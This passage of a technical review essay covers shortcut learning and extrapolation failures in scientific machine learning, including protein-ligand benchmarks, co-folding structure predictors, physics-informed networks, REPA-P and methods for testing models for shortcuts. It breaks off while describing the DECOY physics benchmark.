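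The size of Pafnucy's drop is uncertain. *Metrics computed on the CASF 2016* lists an error of 1.46 for Pafnucy trained on the 2020 version of PDBbind, while Graber and colleagues got 1.046. If 1.46 is the better baseline, the filtering barely changed Pafnucy's accuracy.

GEMS's small loss came after a redesign that Pafnucy and GenScore did not have. The first version of GEMS did much worse on CleanSplit, and its designers then improved the architecture and added features from language models trained on proteins and molecules.

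Comparing complexes within the test set gives clearer evidence. In CASF-2016, 144 complexes had no close match in PDBbind even before filtering. GEMS trained on the full PDBbind had an error of 1.483 on these and 1.223 overall, which implies an error of about 0.9 on the other 141. Training on the smaller CleanSplit lowered the error on the 144 to 1.367 and raised the implied error on the other 141 to about 1.2. The overlap had therefore made the overall score look better, while the repetitive data had made predictions for new complexes slightly worse.

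The filter may exaggerate how much the models had memorised, because it takes affinity into account. Suppose a test complex has a pK of 7, and three very similar training complexes have values of 6.5, 7.4 and 9.2. The filter removes the first two and keeps the third, because Graber and colleagues wanted to preserve cases where a small structural change has a large effect. The remaining neighbour then misleads any method that relies on similarity, even a reasonable one.

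Graber and colleagues take the ligand-only network's larger error on CleanSplit, 1.572, as a sign that GEMS bases its predictions on a genuine understanding of how proteins and ligands interact. Comparing that error with the yardstick of 2.18 suggests a more modest conclusion, because the ligand alone still accounts for about 48% of the variation on CleanSplit, compared with 64% for the full network. The protein improves the predictions, but three quarters of the variation GEMS explains can be explained without it.

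Earlier work found that similar training cases don't account for all of learned models' accuracy. *The Impact of Protein Structure and Sequence Similarity* removed the 68% of training proteins most similar to the test proteins, and the learned model RF-Score-v3 still beat the best classical method in the comparison. Li, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Machine-learning scoring functions trained on complexes dissimilar to the test set*, reported a similar advantage on a blind benchmark. These results are compatible with CleanSplit, since beating a classical formula is easier than matching a published benchmark score. Removing similar proteins also doesn't remove similar ligands, so a rule that uses only the ligand could still work after the 68% cut.

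Researchers have since started using stricter splits. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) tests GEMS and GenScore on splits that limit how similar the binding pockets in the test set are to those in the training set.

The close matches between PDBbind and CASF-2016 are mainly data leakage. The ligand-only result is closer to a shortcut, because it shows that the ligand alone is enough for a good score. To find out whether a model that is also given the protein uses this shortcut, researchers have to change the protein and keep the ligand the same.

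### Binding sites that should no longer bind

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, which are co-folding models that predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together. The main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and several positively charged amino acids in CDK2's binding pocket hold it in place.

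The researchers found the 11 amino acids whose side chains came within 3.5 Å of ATP and replaced all of them in three ways. Glycine, which has almost no side chain, removes the contacts. Phenylalanine fills the pocket with bulky, oily rings. The third edit replaced each amino acid with a very different one, using the distance

d = √((Δp/σ_p)² + (Δv/σ_v)²)

where Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume, and σ_p and σ_v are the standard deviations of those differences. For example, aspartate, which is small and charged, became tryptophan, which is large and mostly oily, at a distance of 4.88.

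To check that the edits really prevented binding, Masters and colleagues ran physics-based simulations of ATP moving in and out of the pocket.

| Edit to CDK2's pocket | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All close to the known position, with errors of 0.2 to 2.2 Å |
| All glycine | 0.42 | All kept the same way of binding |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept ATP fully in the pocket, the others moved it but stayed near |
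| Very different amino acids | 0.00 | ATP stayed in the original site |

In several predictions for the last two edits, atoms overlapped in physically impossible ways. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test on another enzyme, MEK1, with an inhibitor that was not in the training data. Three of the models again kept the inhibitor near its original position after every edit. RoseTTAFold All-Atom had failed to place the inhibitor correctly even in the unedited protein.

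They then made the same three edits in all 285 CASF-2016 complexes and ran AlphaFold3 on them. More than half of the ligands it had placed within 2 Å of the correct position stayed there after each type of edit. AlphaFold3 gives each prediction a confidence score out of 100, with above 70 usually counting as high, but these scores didn't single out the failures. Among predictions scoring above 80, the ligand was in its original position in 78% of the unedited complexes and still in 42% to 52% of the edited ones. The share was about the same at other confidence levels, so discarding low-confidence predictions wouldn't have solved the problem. The models learn to estimate confidence from real structures, where a familiar protein usually does have a working pocket.

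The glycine edit is weaker evidence than the other two. In the simulations, ATP stayed bound 42% of the time because it could still touch the protein's backbone and had plenty of room, so a model that left it in place was not clearly wrong. Masters and colleagues also simulated only some of the systems. That binding would stop is therefore an assumption for most of the 285 complexes, though a reasonable one for the two harsher edits.

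The researchers also kept the protein and changed the ligand, replacing ATP's negatively charged phosphates with one to three positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 partly moved the ligand once it had all three groups, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly changed their predictions.

In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks its hydrogen bonds with the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase. Simulated binding fell from 0.91 to 0.81 after one methyl group and to 0.06 after two. Boltz-1 still placed the fully methylated sugar close to the original site. Chai-1 moved the sugar out after the first methyl group. The researchers describe this as the expected response, but according to their own simulations, the sugar should still have been bound most of the time.

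These experiments come close to the standard set by the balls that turned into squares, because the researchers changed specific parts of the input whose physical effect they could predict. They showed that the models mostly ignored the chemistry of the pocket. What the models used instead is less certain, though Masters and colleagues suggest it was the overall protein sequence. Most co-folding models search for related proteins and align their sequences with the input. CDK2 has about 300 amino acids, so after 11 of them are changed, the search probably still finds the same relatives, and much of the model's input stays the same. Editing the alignment as well as the sequence would test this explanation.

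The edits also contain both kinds of shift. The familiar sequence no longer predicts a working pocket, which is a correlation shift, and a pocket lined with 11 phenylalanines is unlike anything in the training data. Almost all the ligands in the training structures bind, so the models had few examples of ligands that don't.

### Results on newer structure predictors

Boltz-2, announced in June 2025, also predicts affinity. Its designers trained it on 1.2 million binding measurements, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). The Boltz models can apply simple physical rules while they generate a structure, such as pushing overlapping atoms apart. This should help with the impossible overlaps, but the models can still place a ligand in a pocket that wouldn't hold it.

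Tests of single mutations suggest that Boltz-2 still responds too little to changes in a protein. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predicted changes in protein shape with experimental measurements, so its results don't depend on an assumption about what a mutation should do. AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 had similarly limited accuracy, particularly for the mutations that disrupted the structure most.

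Boltz-2 may also rely on similarity to ligands in its training data. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* tested how well Boltz-2 separates molecules that bind a protein from those that don't. For the protein JAK2, the top fifth of Boltz-2's ranking contained about four fifths of the binders, which was comparable to a computationally intensive physics-based method. For AmpC, Boltz-2 did worse than ordinary docking, a fast method that fits ligands into a protein's pocket. Across the proteins tested, it did better when the binders resembled molecules in ChEMBL, a public database that supplied much of its training data. This pattern is consistent with memorisation, but a support gap would also produce it.

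*Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* gives a more specific example. A structure of the enzyme LRRK2 with an inhibitor, published in 2025, showed one tyrosine in the pocket pointing in a direction not seen in any earlier published structure. Predictions that got the enzyme's overall shape right placed the inhibitor within 1.3 Å of its true position, but Boltz-2 and RoseTTAFold3 consistently gave the tyrosine the orientation seen in earlier structures. A correctly placed ligand therefore doesn't guarantee a correct pocket. When Chai-1 ran without the alignment of related sequences, it turned the tyrosine in roughly the right direction but got the nearby backbone wrong. This gives some support to the idea that the alignment pulls predictions towards known structures.

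### Learned force fields on strained structures

A force field calculates the energy of an arrangement of atoms. The force on each atom is the negative slope of that energy, and a simulation uses the forces to move the atoms step by step. *Learning Biomolecular Motion* (Deshpande, 2025) describes how learned force fields are fitted to energies from detailed quantum calculations, with the aim of matching their accuracy closely with much less computation.

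A single chemical bond shows what can go wrong when a molecule is strained. Let x be the stretch of the bond from its resting length in ångströms, and suppose the true energy in electronvolts is

E = 4(1 − e^(−2x))²

Near the resting length, the simpler rule 16x² − 32x³ gives almost the same values.

| Stretch x (Å) | True energy (eV) | Simpler rule (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0442 | 0.0440 |
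| 0.05 | 0.0362 | 0.0360 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.99 | −16 |

If the training structures only contain stretches of up to 0.05 Å, both rules fit to within 1%. Beyond a stretch of 0.33 Å, the simpler rule's energy falls as the bond gets longer. A simulation using that rule would push the atoms further apart when it should pull them together, and each step would take the molecule further from the training data. A real network would fail differently, but the data wouldn't prevent this kind of failure.

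This is a support gap because no training structure has a bond that long, and the relation between cues and outputs has not changed. Strain can also come from an unusual combination of ordinary bond lengths and angles. This case resembles the cart whose mass and speed had each appeared in training, but never together.

Deshpande describes networks with built-in symmetry, which calculate the same energy for a molecule however it is rotated. The symmetry extends each training example to every rotated copy of the structure, but it gives no information about a stretched bond, because rotation doesn't change bond lengths.

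A learned force field could also take a true shortcut. A molecule's total energy depends mostly on which atoms it contains, so a network could predict total energies with a small relative error by counting atoms and ignoring their positions. Moving the same atoms to new positions, as happens when a molecule is strained, tests for this shortcut. Training on forces as well as energies should largely prevent it, because a rule that only counts atoms predicts zero force everywhere.

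## What changes when physics or intermediate steps are added to training

Training a force field on forces is one way to rule out a shortcut in advance. Researchers who know the governing equation can go further by adding it to the loss.

They do this with the residual, the amount by which a proposed solution fails to satisfy its equation. For the heated plate, the residual at a point is the value of −∇·(a∇u), which should be zero. A physics-informed loss adds the squared residual to the usual error:

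L = (1/n) Σ (u(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/m) Σ r(zⱼ)²

The first sum is the data error at n points with known values yᵢ. The second, weighted by λ, adds up the squared residual r at m collocation points zⱼ. The residual depends only on the equation and the network's output, so the correct solution at these points can be unknown. *On the convergence of PINNs* (Doumèche, Biau and Boyer, 2023) describes a common version that draws the collocation points at random from the whole region and adds a third sum for errors in the boundary and initial conditions.

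### One solution or many

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) usually solves a single problem. Its input is a position and perhaps a time, its output is the temperature there, and its trained weights describe one temperature field. A plate with different conductivities requires retraining. A neural operator has to handle new conductivity fields, so training must apply the physics term to many fields as well as many points.

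The physics term can let a neural operator train on inputs that have no solved outputs. An engineer who expects plates with a finer grain can generate thousands of such conductivity fields and include them in the physics term without running a solver. That would fill part of a support gap, but only for the kinds of plate that someone thought to include. A PINN's accuracy on one plate is not evidence about other plates.

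The physics may also be incomplete. *Physics-informed machine learning* (Doumèche, 2025) distinguishes solving a known equation from hybrid modelling, where a model fits noisy measurements with help from an equation. In hybrid modelling, some boundary conditions may be missing, or the equations may have infinitely many solutions.

### A zero residual with a wrong answer

Suppose a rod of length 1 is held at 0 degrees at x = 0 and 100 degrees at x = 1. Once its temperature u settles, it satisfies u″ = 0, and the solution is u = 100x. The line u = 50x also satisfies the equation, but it violates the boundary condition at x = 1, where it is wrong by 50 degrees. Every straight line has zero residual, so the temperatures at the ends are needed to determine which line is right.

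| Proposed solution | Residual | Temperature at the ends | Error at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 0 everywhere | 0 and 100 | 0 |
| 50x | 0 everywhere | 0 and 50 | 25 |
| 0 up to x = 0.5, then 200(x − 0.5) | 0 except at x = 0.5 | 0 and 100 | 50 |

The third candidate satisfies both boundary conditions and has a zero residual at any collocation point other than x = 0.5. Its slope jumps there, so heat flows in from the hot end and vanishes in the middle of the rod. A ReLU network consists of such straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the residual barely constrains it. PINNs therefore normally use the smooth function tanh, as Doumèche and colleagues explain.

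A smooth network can still imitate the kink by bending very sharply between two collocation points. Doumèche and colleagues give two examples in which standard PINN training overfits severely, both with networks whose derivatives grow without limit. They prove that a penalty on large weights prevents this overfitting if the penalty shrinks slowly enough. Adding a penalty on the network's derivatives guarantees that it approaches a solution that is also consistent with the physics, but they prove this only for linear equations.

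If the rod's end temperatures are right and the residual |u″| never exceeds ε, the predicted temperature is off by at most ε/8, so a small residual means a small error. But checking the residual at a finite set of collocation points doesn't show that it is small everywhere, and for other equations a small residual can come with a much larger error.

### Times beyond the collocation points

The physics term affects training only where researchers evaluate it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023) trained PINNs on four equations for times between 0 and 0.5 and tested them up to time 1. The errors were practically zero within the training period but grew exponentially after it for all four equations, even though the same equations still applied.

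The errors varied a lot between equations. For a diffusion-reaction equation, the prediction at time 1 was still almost perfect. The errors were much larger for the Allen-Cahn equation and for Burgers' equation, the simple fluid model described earlier. Once a network was accurate within the training period, adding layers, neurons, collocation points or training time made practically no difference beyond that period.

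Fesser and colleagues explain the difference by splitting each solution into waves of different lengths. In their two diffusion problems, all the waves shrink together and their proportions stay the same. In the other two, the proportions change over time, and the networks failed to predict the change. Most of the error was in the long waves, so the short ones weren't the cause. Fesser and colleagues also constructed solutions that contained more and more short waves in fixed proportions, and large enough networks still extrapolated well.

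This is a support gap in time, which an engineer can close without new measurements by placing collocation points at later times. That requires more training, which isn't always practical. Fesser and colleagues also reduced the error by up to 82% by first training on a wider family of equations, even when that training didn't include the later times.

### Overconfidence in Bayesian versions

Bayesian PINNs report an error band with each prediction. In *Predictions with limited data*, Landgren and Taylor (2025) tested such networks on three problems: the equation u″ + eᵘ = 0, the Van der Pol oscillator, and an equation from high-energy physics. By the usual measures, the networks were overconfident on all three. For the oscillator, training enforced the equation from time 0 to time 7 but fixed the position and speed only at the start, and the predictions became less accurate at later times.

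Landgren and Taylor argue that this overconfidence can be "a feature rather than a bug". An equation rules out most candidate solutions, so a network that satisfies it should have narrow uncertainty bands. They calculate an information density to identify where physics has narrowed the bands. This density measures how sensitive the constraints are to changes in the predicted value. For u″ + eᵘ = 0, it is e²ᵘ. They then divide the density by the variance of the predictions. A high ratio suggests that the constraints, rather than abundant data, made the network confident.

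The argument justifies narrow bands, but not bands that miss the true solution. If the equation had led a network to the right answer, that network would pass a calibration test however narrow its bands were. The rod example also shows a limit of the information density. Adding a constant to u doesn't change u″, so the density is zero inside the rod, even though the equation and the end temperatures determine the solution completely. Landgren and Taylor acknowledge that the measure needs different versions for different equations, and offer it as a first diagnostic.

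Some of the overconfidence may come from the training method. In the high-energy physics problem, the term that keeps the weights close to their prior distribution was multiplied by one millionth, which probably made training more likely to produce very narrow distributions. Increasing the weight of the physics residual generally made predictions on this problem less accurate, so it wasn't a simple remedy.

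### REPA-P

Physics-informed losses also work with diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it to generate a field. During training, the model receives a real field with added noise and predicts the clean one. In *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models*, Bastek, Sun and Kochmann (2024) add the squared residual of the predicted field to the loss. They keep the data term because a model trained on the equation alone might generate the same valid field every time.

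When noise is high, the best prediction is an average of many possible clean fields, which may not be valid even if each field is. Suppose conductivity times slope must equal 1. A conductivity of 1 with a slope of 1 satisfies this, as does a conductivity of 2 with a slope of 0.5, but the averages, 1.5 and 0.75, multiply to 1.125. Bastek and colleagues therefore give the residual less weight at high noise levels. In a fluid-flow test, their method, PIDM, reduced the residual by up to two orders of magnitude compared with earlier methods.

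Jia, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think in Physics*, argue that a penalty on the final output leaves the hidden layers free to use shortcuts. Their method, Physics-Informed Representation Alignment (REPA-P), also applies the residual inside the network:

1. The network processes a noisy field as usual.
2. At one or more hidden layers, a small extra network called a head converts the numbers at each grid point into physical quantities, such as permeability and pressure. Interpolation then stretches the result to the full grid.
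3. The training program calculates how far this decoded field violates the equation and its boundary conditions.
4. It adds the squared residual to the loss, with less weight at high noise levels.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the head and the layers before it to reduce the total loss.
6. After training, the researchers discard the heads, so the finished model takes no longer to run.

The total loss is

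L = L_data + c_out · L_output + c_mid · L_hidden

where the two constants weight the residuals of the output and of the decoded hidden fields.

The hidden term measures how closely the decoded field satisfies the physical equation, without comparing it with the correct field. When the model generates flow through a porous material, the head produces both the permeability and the pressure, so any pair that satisfies the equation has a low residual, even if it differs from the pair in the final output. In the electrostatics task, the charges are part of the input and the potential is zero at the edges, so only one potential has a zero residual.

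Jia and colleagues argue that the hidden penalty works because its training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. They prove an upper limit on how much signal from the output penalty can reach a hidden layer, but this doesn't show that the signal is weak.

REPA-P was added to four existing methods and tested on porous flow, structural design, electrostatics and turbulence. The largest reduction in the residual was 66.4%, for PIDM on electrostatics. The median reduction was about 35% across all 24 comparisons with the main architecture. In the turbulence task, the residual measures only whether the velocity fluctuation is zero at the wall and the field is smooth, so a lower value is little evidence that the output obeys the laws of fluid motion.

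Only the structural design task included an out-of-distribution test. The model has to design the stiffest structure for given supports and loads, using a limited amount of material. Of 30,000 optimised designs, 24,000 were used for training and 1,500 went into each of two test sets. One test set had boundary conditions like those in training, and the other had unseen ones. The table shows the compliance error, which is how far the generated design's flexibility is from the best design's.

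| Method | Familiar conditions, without → with REPA-P | Unseen conditions, without → with REPA-P | Reduction on unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Diffusion | 15.57% → 7.49% | 13.45% → 8.21% | 39.0% |
| DiffusionPDE | 17.62% → 8.40% | 19.58% → 9.93% | 49.3% |
| CoCoGen | 20.16% → 11.26% | 17.34% → 10.82% | 37.6% |
| PIDM | 9.24% → 4.17% | 7.93% → 5.05% | 36.3% |

The abstract's claim of up to 49.3% better robustness comes from DiffusionPDE, the least accurate baseline on unseen conditions. For PIDM, the most accurate baseline, the error fell by 36.3% and the residual by only 3.9%. When PIDM used a transformer architecture, the error on unseen conditions fell by 47.4%.

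### Whether the baselines relied on shortcuts

These results don't show that the baselines had learned shortcuts. A shortcut that depended on the training conditions should have made them less accurate on unseen conditions, but three of the four were more accurate on those than on the familiar ones. REPA-P's advantage over PIDM was also smaller on unseen conditions than on familiar ones, where it reduced the error by 54.9%.

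Jia and colleagues mention memorised correlations and grid artefacts as possible shortcuts, but they measure only errors and residuals, and don't identify or change any cue. The residuals of the decoded hidden fields fell by 47% to 100%, but the added loss trains the network to reduce them. REPA-P may well improve accuracy without removing any shortcut.

The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, also leave the cause uncertain. On electrostatics, adding a head at the bottleneck, the most compressed layer, reduced PIDM's residual from 0.381 to 0.128. Adding one at the output layer instead reduced it to 0.188, about three quarters of that improvement, so much of the gain may come from extra physics training in general rather than from changing the hidden layers.

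On structural design, no single head position was best on both test sets. A head in the encoder, the first part of the network, gave errors of 4.17% on familiar conditions and 9.07% on unseen ones. A head at the bottleneck gave 7.21% and 5.05%. The errors reported for REPA-P, 4.17% and 5.05%, match the lower figure on each test set, so it is unclear whether one trained network achieved both.

The weight of the hidden penalty had an erratic effect. At six weights rising from 0.001 to 0.5, the error on familiar conditions was 11.23%, 4.17%, 9.46%, 6.47%, 7.84% and 9.95%. Three of these are worse than the 9.24% without REPA-P. Variation between training runs could explain much of this pattern, and repeating the runs with different seeds would show how much.

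### Networks that learn algorithms

The training data for porous flow contain only settled fields, so REPA-P's decoded fields aren't records of real intermediate states. Algorithms allow a cleaner comparison, since a program can log every step. The CLRS benchmark, named after a standard textbook, contains tasks such as sorting and finding shortest paths. Networks train on small inputs, typically with up to 16 items, and are tested on inputs with 64. Researchers can train them on the answers alone or add "hints", which record the algorithm's state after each step.

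In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) trained networks without hints. They improved the architecture and added an objective that encourages similar internal computations for inputs that an algorithm would treat alike. For example, a sorting algorithm that only compares numbers takes the same steps for 5, 2, 9 as for 50, 20, 90. The networks were competitive with those trained on hints and set new records on several tasks, including sorting.

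Hints may not help, partly because they tie a network to one way of solving the problem. Insertion sort places one number at a time, so a mistake can affect every later step. If each step is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, all 64 steps are right only about 53% of the time. A network that compares all the numbers at once could instead count how many are smaller than each one. In the list 5, 2, 9, 4, two numbers are smaller than 5, so 5 belongs in third place.

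These results count against the claim that networks need intermediate steps to generalise. But they don't show that inputs and outputs are enough, because the extra objective uses knowledge about which inputs are equivalent. A network's design can also guide it without recorded steps. For example, limiting a transformer to two past positions made it represent gravitational forces more accurately.

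Hints can still work very well with a suitable architecture. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), Rodionov and Prokhorenkova restricted networks to a finite set of internal states and trained them on the algorithm's changes from one state to the next. The networks got perfect test scores, and the restriction made it possible to prove that the learned algorithms were correct for any input. Most physical simulations don't have such a small set of states, so this result may not carry over to them.

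### What an architecture can guarantee

A penalty makes violations costly, but an architecture can make some of them impossible. For the rod, a designer could define the output as

u(x) = 100x + x(1 − x)N(x)

where N is a network. The second term is zero at both ends, so the end temperatures are always right and the model can't return 50x. It can still return the kinked solution from the table, because the formula doesn't restrict what happens between the ends.

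The conservation correction used with DiverseNO adjusts a finished prediction, but a network can also conserve a total by design. For example, it can predict the flow between neighbouring cells and subtract from one cell exactly what it adds to the next. Suppose three insulated cells contain 10, 4 and 1 units of heat. If 2 units flow from the first cell to the second and 1 unit from the second to the third, the result is 8, 5 and 2. If the network gets the direction of the first flow wrong, the result is 12, 1 and 2. The total is still 15, even though heat has flowed from a colder cell to a hotter one.

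Other designs conserve energy. In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019), Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski train a network to represent an energy function H(q, p), where q is position and p is momentum. The motion then follows from

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

which keep H constant apart from numerical errors. But H is the energy that the network has learned, which may not be the true energy. If the true energy of a spring is p²/2 + q²/2 and the network learns p²/2 + q², its motion conserves the wrong energy and oscillates 41% too fast. Training data would expose this error in the range they cover, but the network could make a similar one for wider swings.

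Building a symmetry into a network can fill an entire support gap. Doubling the conductivity everywhere in the heated plate leaves the temperatures unchanged, because the equation −∇·(a∇u) = 0 still holds. A network that first divides the conductivity field by its average therefore receives the same input for a plate and a copy that conducts a hundred times better. Using relative humidity in climate models similarly makes unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. But dividing by the average doesn't help when the conductivity field has a finer grain, because it leaves the field's pattern unchanged. The designer also has to choose the right symmetry. If the plate contained a heat source, the overall conductivity would affect the temperatures, and the same design would produce errors.

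Another approach restricts the outputs a model can produce. In *About the trustworthiness of physics-based machine learning*, Degen, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) built surrogate models for the stress in rock around possible nuclear waste sites. They ran 100 to 200 simulations and extracted a small set of basis functions, which are patterns that can be added together to reproduce the results. A statistical model then predicts how much of each pattern to use. The surrogates were about a million times faster than the simulations, with global errors below 0.01%.

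This restriction rules out many nonsensical stress fields, but it doesn't ensure that a prediction satisfies the equation. The simulations used different rock properties, and a mixture of solutions for different rocks isn't generally a solution for any particular rock. The amount of each pattern also comes from a fit to the simulations. Degen and colleagues use the surrogates only within preset ranges of the inputs.

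A restriction can also settle a question that the data leave open. In the launcher example, the laboratory could allow only formulas of the form k·m·v², where k is a unitless number, because no other product of powers of mass and speed has units of energy. A single ordinary run then gives k = ½, and the model predicts the correct energy of 1 for the cart with m = 2 and v = 1. If each cart also carried a compressed spring, the formula would be missing a term, and no value of k would fit all the runs.

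## How to test a trained model for shortcuts

A model with physics built in can still use a shortcut in place of any rule its designers didn't specify. A useful test has to include cases where the intended rule and a likely shortcut give different answers. Some of these tests need only the existing data.

### Holding out whole groups

A random split usually puts cases from the same hospital, laboratory or simulation run in both the training set and the test set. A stricter split holds out a whole group, such as one hospital's patients, or a whole range of conditions, such as all plates above a certain conductivity. If the error is much larger on the held-out group than on a random split, the model may rely on something specific to its training groups.

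Some devices estimate blood sugar with light instead of a blood sample. With 100 readings from each of 20 volunteers, a random split puts almost every volunteer in both the training and test sets, so a model could take a shortcut by recognising the person and predicting their usual level. The review *Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Monitoring Using Machine Learning and Optical Approaches* rates the shortcut risk of 37 studies of such devices. A study counts as low-risk only if its researchers tested on people who were not in the training data, left out inputs such as age and body mass index, and gave evidence that the accuracy came from the optical signal.

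Group splits also help keep near-duplicates of training samples out of the test set. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* describes a model that seemed to predict lung-cancer mutations from tissue images, but may have benefited from confounding factors or from samples that appeared in both the training and test sets.

If a model fails on a held-out group, the failure doesn't identify the cue it relied on, and may only mean that the training data lacked similar examples. A model can also pass by using a shortcut, because the new group may contain the same cue. For example, researchers trained early COVID-19 detectors on positive chest X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections could serve as a cue. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that such cues can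 also be present in external test data, so an external test alone may not expose a model that relies on them.

A high average accuracy can also hide failures on a small group of cases. Suppose a scanner marking points to the right diagnosis for 900 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. A model that relies on the marking is right for 95% of these patients and 20% of the others, which is 87.5% overall. A model that relies on the lungs is right for 85% of each group. The first model has the higher average, but it misdiagnoses 80 of the 100 patients for whom the marking doesn't point to the right diagnosis.

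Jarvis's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes how MIT researchers found real cases of this. They trained thousands of models in one setting, applied them in another, and used an algorithm called OODSelect to look for cases that the most accurate models got wrong. The best model on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. A search like this can pick out cases by chance or because they are hard for every model. The researchers separated the hardest cases, but an engineer should still check the remaining ones with newly trained models.

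### Removing the information the intended rule needs

A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of the input, leaving out information the intended rule needs. If the baseline does nearly as well as the full model, the full model's score isn't evidence that it uses the intended rule. The network that predicted binding strength from the ligand alone was one example. With the launcher that fixes v = 2m, a network given only the mass could predict every energy exactly.

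*Obscured-ensemble models for genomic prediction* describes a similar result in genetics. Ubbens and colleagues predicted an individual's traits using only the positions where its genetic markers matched another individual's, without the markers' values. The model could infer how closely the two were related, but not which gene variants they had. Relatedness does help predict traits, but it would probably help much less in an unrelated population.

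A partial-input baseline can show that the data contain a shortcut, but not whether the full model uses it. To test the full model, researchers can mask part of its input at test time, though masked images are unusual and may cause errors for that reason. *Mask of Truth* compares the accuracy of networks on medical images with different parts masked. It found strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays and none for glaucoma in eye photographs. The glaucoma networks could still rely on a shortcut inside the region that doctors examine, because masking that region removes the shortcut along with the signs of disease.

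### Predicting something the input shouldn't reveal

In a negative control, researchers train a model to predict something that the input shouldn't reveal. If the model does better than guessing, the data contain cues that nobody intended. Hill, Koback and Schilling did this with knee X-rays in a December 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*. They trained networks on more than 25,000 images to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

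The networks had some success predicting from knee X-rays whether people drank beer or ate refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls the accuracy surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls it moderate for the refried beans. Hill and colleagues attribute the accuracy to cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. A network could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

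Recognising the site can help a model predict a patient's diet. Suppose two sites supply equal numbers of patients, and 70% of patients at one site drink beer, compared with 40% at the other. A model that always answers "yes" is right 55% of the time. A model that recognises the site and gives the more common answer there is right 65% of the time, even if nothing about the knee itself indicates whether the patient drinks beer.

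Removing the cues was difficult. Hill describes how a network that could no longer use one cue learned another it had not used before. We would expect this if several cues fit the data and training favours the easiest.

The study shows that knee X-rays contain such cues and that networks can extract them, but not that a network trained to detect arthritis uses them. It's also debatable how much about a person's diet should be predictable from a knee X-ray, since diet varies with age, sex and weight, which can all affect the joint.

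Negative controls can replace the inputs instead of the target. *Predicting dominant terrestrial biomes at a global scale using machine learning algorithms* cites a study that used randomly chosen classical paintings as inputs to predict where species live. These models sometimes scored higher than models with relevant environmental data, probably because neighbouring places get similar colours and also tend to have the same species, so a colour roughly indicates location. Holding out whole regions for testing should remove much of this advantage.

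For the heated plate, heat capacity would be a good target, because it has no effect on the settled temperatures. A network that receives only conductivities and settled temperatures should predict it no better than guessing. If the network does better, whoever generated the plates probably linked heat capacity to conductivity, for example by choosing from a list of real metals.

### Edits with a known effect

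A controlled change to the input is more informative, because it tests the trained model itself. Physics often determines how the answer should change. Rotating an isolated molecule by 90° must leave its energy unchanged and rotate the forces by 90°. Doubling the total force on a cart must double its acceleration. An engineer can compare the predictions before and after the change without running a solver.

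Such edits can separate rules that fit the training data equally well. If an engineer doubles a launcher cart's speed and keeps its mass the same, ½mv² quadruples, 2m³ doesn't change, and v³/4 becomes eight times as large.

A good test set includes edits to the input that should change the answer as well as edits that shouldn't. A network that returns the same energy for every molecule passes every rotation test. The inductive bias probe described earlier uses two scores for the same reason. Altering the binding sites should have changed the structure predictors' output, but their predictions mostly stayed the same.

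A model that has learned a wrong rule can still pass an invariance test, since a wrong energy formula can also be unaffected by rotation. A model may also fail only because the edit created an unfamiliar input. For example, rewriting kilograms as grams is a fair test for a language model that reads the units, but for a network that receives bare numbers, it makes the input 1,000 times as large.

Images are harder to edit cleanly. *RoentMod* uses a generative model to add one disease to a chest X-ray that had no findings, then checks whether a classifier's predictions for other diseases change. In existing classifiers, adding one disease often raised the predicted probability of others. Some of the increase may come from the generator, which could add signs of a second disease if the two often occur together in real scans.

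*Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that small, structured changes to the input could destabilise accurate models in five fields, including climate modelling, quantum chemistry and fluid dynamics. Such changes reveal instability, but they identify a shortcut only if they correspond to a cue that someone can name.

### Irrelevant details in physics problems

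*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) introduces DECOY, a benchmark of 155 families of physics problems. Each family has four versions that differ only in a detail that does not affect the answer. For example, one family asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory whose floor area is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m², and the answer is always 36 joules.

A computer algebra program proves that the detail is irrelevant by solving the governing law for the answer and checking that the detail isn't among the remaining variables. In this family of problems, those variables include mass and speed but not floor area. For problems that restate a quantity in other units, the program proves that the conversion is exact. It also recalculates each answer.

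To measure sensitivity, Mishra and colleagues calculated the probability p that a language model gives to the correct answer in each version:

sensitivity = the largest value of ln p(first version) − ln p(other version)

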